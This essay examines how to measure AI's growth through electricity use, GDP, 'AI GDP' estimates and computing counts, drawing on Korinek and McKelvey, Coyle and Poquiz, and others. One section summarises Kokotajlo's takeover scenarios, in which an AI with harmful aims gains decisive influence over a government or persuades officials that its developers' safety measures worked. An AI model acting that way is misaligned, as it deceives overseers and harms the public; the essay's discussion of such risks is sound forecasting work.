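Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and their consumption had grown by 12% a year over the previous five years, according to IEA figures cited by Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*. The share is higher in the United States, where the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put it at 4.4% in 2023. Both shares include data centres that handle email, video and other non-AI computing.

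The Bank of Canada staff paper *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates the figures for AI alone. It puts the cost of AI's electricity in the United States at $11.9 billion in 2025. At 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays, that would buy 140 terawatt-hours, or about 3% of the electricity the country generated. The table compares the paper's estimates with national totals.

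| Measure for the United States | Increase from 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Real GDP | about 5% |
| Total electricity use | about 5% |
| Cost of electricity for AI | 5-fold |
| Spending on AI computing | 6-fold |
| AI computing power | 10-fold |
| AI output, adjusted for quality | about 570-fold |
| Real "AI GDP" | 744-fold |

Electricity demand was growing again after a long plateau. The change was much less noticeable in primary energy use, because AI's 140 terawatt-hours are only about 1% of the American total, even including the heat lost in power stations.

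Tonnage would have been even less informative. Korinek and McKelvey put American AI computing power in 2025 at 10.7 million H100 equivalents. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10.7 million H100s and their servers would weigh about 170,000 tonnes, less than the cement Americans use in a day. The buildings weigh far more, but a tonne of concrete counts the same in the statistics whether it is used in a data centre or a car park.

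### From electricity to "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey start with projections of the electricity that American AI data centres use. They divide this energy among the types of chip in use, then use each type's power draw to calculate how many hours it runs. Multiplying the hours by each chip's speed gives total computation. Multiplying the hours by the lowest rental price available for each chip gives spending, which rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. Much of this is imputed rent, since many companies own the chips they use.

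As a check, they make a separate estimate from chip sales and consider the two estimates consistent after allowing for geography. But the sales figures cover the whole world and show spending growing by 291% in 2024, twice the American rate. The comparison supports the conclusion that growth was very fast, but not a precise figure.

To calculate AI GDP, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island that buys power and labour from the human economy. The island's GDP is the value of its final products minus the cost of what it buys from outside.

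| Component in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing used to train and develop models | 110 |
| AI services | 164 |
| Electricity | −12 |
| Labour | −11 |
| AI GDP | 251 |

The total is about 0.8% of American GDP and similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. It grew by about 145% in both 2024 and 2025.

Most of these components are calculated from the estimate of computing costs, using assumptions. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that half goes to developing models and half to running them for users, known as inference. They also assume that AI services bring in 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them. The $251 billion is therefore mainly an estimate of the cost of AI computing rather than its value to users. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, but did this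 research in his academic role.

### How a $251 billion sector can grow by 2,600%

Nominal AI GDP grew by 145% in 2025, while real AI GDP grew by 2,658%. The rates differ because the price of a given quality of AI fell almost as fast as output rose.

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Korinek and McKelvey group models by their scores on standard tests and track the lowest price per token in each group. They link these prices with a chained Fisher index, as BEA does for GDP. The index falls by 97% a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens of the same quality each year. But models' answers also become 2.2 times as long each year. After allowing for this, Korinek and McKelvey conclude that a dollar buys 16 times as much useful output each year, a price fall of about 94%.

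Spending on inference grew 2.4-fold in 2025. Multiplying this by 16 gives a 39-fold increase in output. The table shows how the result would change with a different price index.

| Assumed yearly fall in price | Growth in inference output, 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 142% |
| 30% | 246% |
| 80% | about 1,100% |
| 94%, the estimate in the paper | about 3,800% |
| 97%, with no allowance for longer answers | about 8,400% |

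Official statisticians rarely find prices falling by more than 20% to 30% a year, even for semiconductors. If prices fell by 30%, AI would be growing by hundreds of percent rather than thousands. Even the allowance for longer answers changes the result by a factor of two, and a longer answer may contain better reasoning or may just take longer to read.

Korinek and McKelvey accept that test scores may not reflect economic value. A drop in the cost of running a model from $100 to $3 is a large gain for a company that runs it all day, but a small one for someone who wants help with one letter and would have been happy with last year's model.

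The paper also expresses real AI GDP in 2023 dollars, which gives $31 trillion by 2025, about the size of the American economy. This has the same problem as valuing modern computers at 1970 prices.

The effect on the whole economy is more plausible when AI's growth is weighted by its share of GDP. AI GDP was about 0.35% of American GDP in 2024, so growth of 2,658% would add about 9 percentage points to national growth at 2024 prices. It would add 0.8 points at 2025 prices, and about 5 using a Fisher index. Korinek and McKelvey's own method gives an upper bound of 4 points for 2025, assuming that every improvement in AI leads to an equal improvement in the final goods and services made with it.

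Korinek and McKelvey don't believe that this happened, and they say that errors in measuring AI are too small to change headline GDP much today. Economists found similar errors in measuring computers and the internet, but those errors were too small to explain the slowdown in productivity. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually be different because it may replace workers, whereas earlier computers mostly helped them. Firms would then compare the price of AI with a worker's wage rather than with the price of last year's model. The price might stop falling so quickly, and growth in AI output would add much more to GDP.

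A reader of the newsletter Import AI, which had covered the paper, objected that economists already know GDP is a trailing indicator. The reader considered this part of GDP's value, because it shows whether a predicted transformation is happening. The objection is reasonable, but a finance ministry planning taxes for the next ten years also needs a leading indicator.

### What Coyle would measure alongside GDP

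Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, argue that conventional statistics show a transformation only after long lags. OpenAI had about 400 million weekly users in 2025, but fewer than 4% of them paid. As with other free goods, household spending therefore shows little of the benefit to the rest. Surveys like those behind GDP-B could estimate that benefit.

AI's use inside firms is harder to measure. Statistical agencies don't collect data on which AI services firms buy, and adoption surveys usually record whether a firm uses AI but not how much. In two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but that figure could include both firms that had tried a chatbot once and firms that had rebuilt their business around AI.

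Even perfect records of purchases could miss the most important change. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of steam power. An input-output table from the early nineteenth century would have shown cotton mills buying more steam engines and selling more cloth, but not that production had moved from cottages to factories. Someone would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see that.

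A free chatbot, like Wikipedia, can lower GDP while making people better off, for example by saving a patient the fee for a doctor's visit. Public services raise a similar problem. Statisticians often value them at what they cost to provide, so a school or welfare office that does the same work for less money can appear to produce less.

In Arab News' *A world of abundance?*, Coyle calls GDP "at best" a lagging indicator of structural change and recommends also tracking energy use, data use and labour market changes. Her paper with Poquiz adds surveys of the tasks workers do, records of how people spend their time, and the time firms take to make things. Production times could show AI's effects directly, since many past productivity gains came from faster production.

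Coyle and Poquiz consider national electricity output a useful indicator of AI use, partly because it is easy to measure. It has two weaknesses as a measure of how much a country uses AI. A data centre in one country can serve users in another, so the electricity may show up in the wrong place. Chips also become more efficient. Kim and colleagues write the relationship as

electricity = computing × energy per operation

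Evidence suggests that chips do about 1.3 times as much computing per unit of energy each year as they did the year before. If computing triples in a year, electricity use would therefore rise about 2.3-fold, which is close to the growth in AI's power costs that Korinek and McKelvey estimate. After two years at these rates, computing would have risen ninefold and electricity use about fivefold.

Over longer periods, the link between electricity use and the amount of AI is much looser. In a model of the American energy system, Kim and colleagues find that AI data centres would use about 830 terawatt-hours in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity, if efficiency stopped improving. With faster improvement in chip efficiency, demand falls so much that they consider the result implausible. The same electricity use could therefore accompany very different amounts of AI.

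### Whether the decisive events could come first

Electricity use and GDP could both rise too late to warn of the events that matter most. Kokotajlo makes this argument about GDP in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He is concerned with a "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI could cause both that loss and faster economic growth, but he sees no reason to expect them to happen at the same time.

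Kokotajlo's scenarios rely on differences in cost and speed. AI can accelerate the whole economy only if it is cheaper than the many workers it replaces, and firms have to design products, build factories and get past regulators. One very capable system might be enough to gain decisive influence over a government, even if it cost $1 million a day to run. An AI with harmful aims might only need to persuade officials that its developers' safety measures had worked. In other scenarios, rival states keep their best AI for themselves, or people use AI for propaganda that makes it harder for society to respond to danger.

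He also cites Europe's rise as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for others to prevent their dominance, but world economic growth didn't clearly pick up until around 1850.

One commenter supported the argument by citing research showing that adopting technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can require so much reorganisation that output falls at first. Another expected AI persuasion to become a serious risk within ten years but would have bet against language models raising annual growth above 20% in that time.

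Kokotajlo criticised Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, and reports that Christiano was not convinced. Christiano expected developers to bring AI products to market much faster than earlier technologies, so the economy would have months or years to speed up before much better systems arrived. He also objected to the historical precedent, and Kokotajlo himself warns against relying on it too heavily.

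The evidence since 2020 fits part of each view. AI products have quickly reached hundreds of millions of people, as Christiano expected, but average GDP growth has remained ordinary while AI has become far more capable. No point of no return has clearly occurred either, so the evidence doesn't show whether one would come before or after GDP growth accelerates.

Kokotajlo's argument applies to energy and tonnage at least as strongly as to GDP. Suppose an AI that costs $1 million a day runs on chips that rent for $2 an hour. It would need about 21,000 chips, which might draw 30 megawatts with cooling, less than 0.01% of average American electricity generation. Their weight would be just as insignificant in national totals. Christiano's reply defends GDP better than it defends the physical measures, because the products that companies can release in months are mostly software. GDP includes subscriptions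 to that software, but energy use and tonnage can't rise much until power stations, mines and robots are built.

In the European precedent, too, a count of ocean-going warships would have been far more useful than a total for energy or output. World energy use grew slowly before 1800, and England's rising coal consumption mostly reflected home heating. For AI, the closest equivalent to the warship count is probably a count of advanced chips, since developers have to install them before they can run the systems that worry Kokotajlo.

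The essay *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* considers the related question of which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. The obvious answer is the number of typists. Coyle and Poquiz's surveys of tasks would extend that approach to jobs that keep their titles while AI takes over much of the work.

### A mathematical proof in the statistics

AI's achievements in mathematics in 2026 show that a large advance can occur without affecting either GDP or energy use. Carollo and colleagues cite the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem as an example of AI speeding up research. The problem concerns the equations for fluid flow, and mathematicians had worked on it for generations. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution.

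The prize adds nothing to GDP because it is a transfer. National accounts would include the cost of the research as investment. If a proof required 10,000 chips running for a month, for example, the computing would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, or 0.00005% of American GDP. The chips would use about 10 gigawatt-hours, which the United States generates in little more than a minute. A failed attempt that used the same amount of computing would add just as much to GDP and electricity use.

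A mathematical proof doesn't noticeably raise GDP, whether an AI or a human produces it, and it may have no economic value for decades, or ever. A proof by AI matters to forecasters as evidence of what AI can do, and the best way to record that is to keep a list of difficult problems and note when AI solves them. Counting computation would not help, because the same chips could do just as much computation generating advertisements.

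### Computation as a physical measure

Computation has nevertheless shown the AI expansion more clearly than any other physical measure. It is fairly easy to count, since a few companies design most of the advanced chips and publish their speeds. It also grows before productivity does. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a major technology, in which better capabilities and lower costs lead to investment and adoption, and only later to measurable productivity gains. AI computing power in the United States grew tenfold while the country's productivity growth stayed within its normal range.

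Korinek and McKelvey note that counting the operations a chip can perform leaves out improvements in memory and in the connections between chips, so it understates the progress of newer hardware. Chips also sit idle some of the time, and anyone estimating computation from chip sales has to guess how much.

Better algorithms cause a much larger problem. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements make models three times as efficient each year. If so, an operation in 2025 achieved about as much as nine in 2023, and the tenfold rise in computing power was equivalent to a 90-fold rise at 2023 efficiency. Counting operations is therefore similar to measuring lighting by its electricity use, but AI has no unit of output equivalent to the lumen. Test scores are the nearest substitute, and Korinek and McKelvey used them to estimate a 570-fold rise.

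Efficiency gains could even reduce computation while AI became more useful. If a hospital needs a fixed number of scans read each day and a new algorithm reads them with a third of the operations, the hospital's computing falls by two-thirds with no loss to patients. Kim and colleagues measure AI output in operations, so their model would show a fall in output.

Computation can also rise without much effect on the wider economy. Bitcoin miners run specialised chips that make huge numbers of calculations to secure a payment network, and a measure of total computation that included them would have risen steeply in the 2010s. Computing power also grew enormously in the decades after 1970, while growth in rich economies slowed.

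Tracking how much revenue rises with each doubling of computing, as Shulman suggests, could help separate useful growth from the rest. The Bank of Canada paper can't provide that test because it calculates AI revenue as a fixed multiple of computing costs. Researchers would need sales figures from the AI companies, covering the same services and years as the estimates of computing power.
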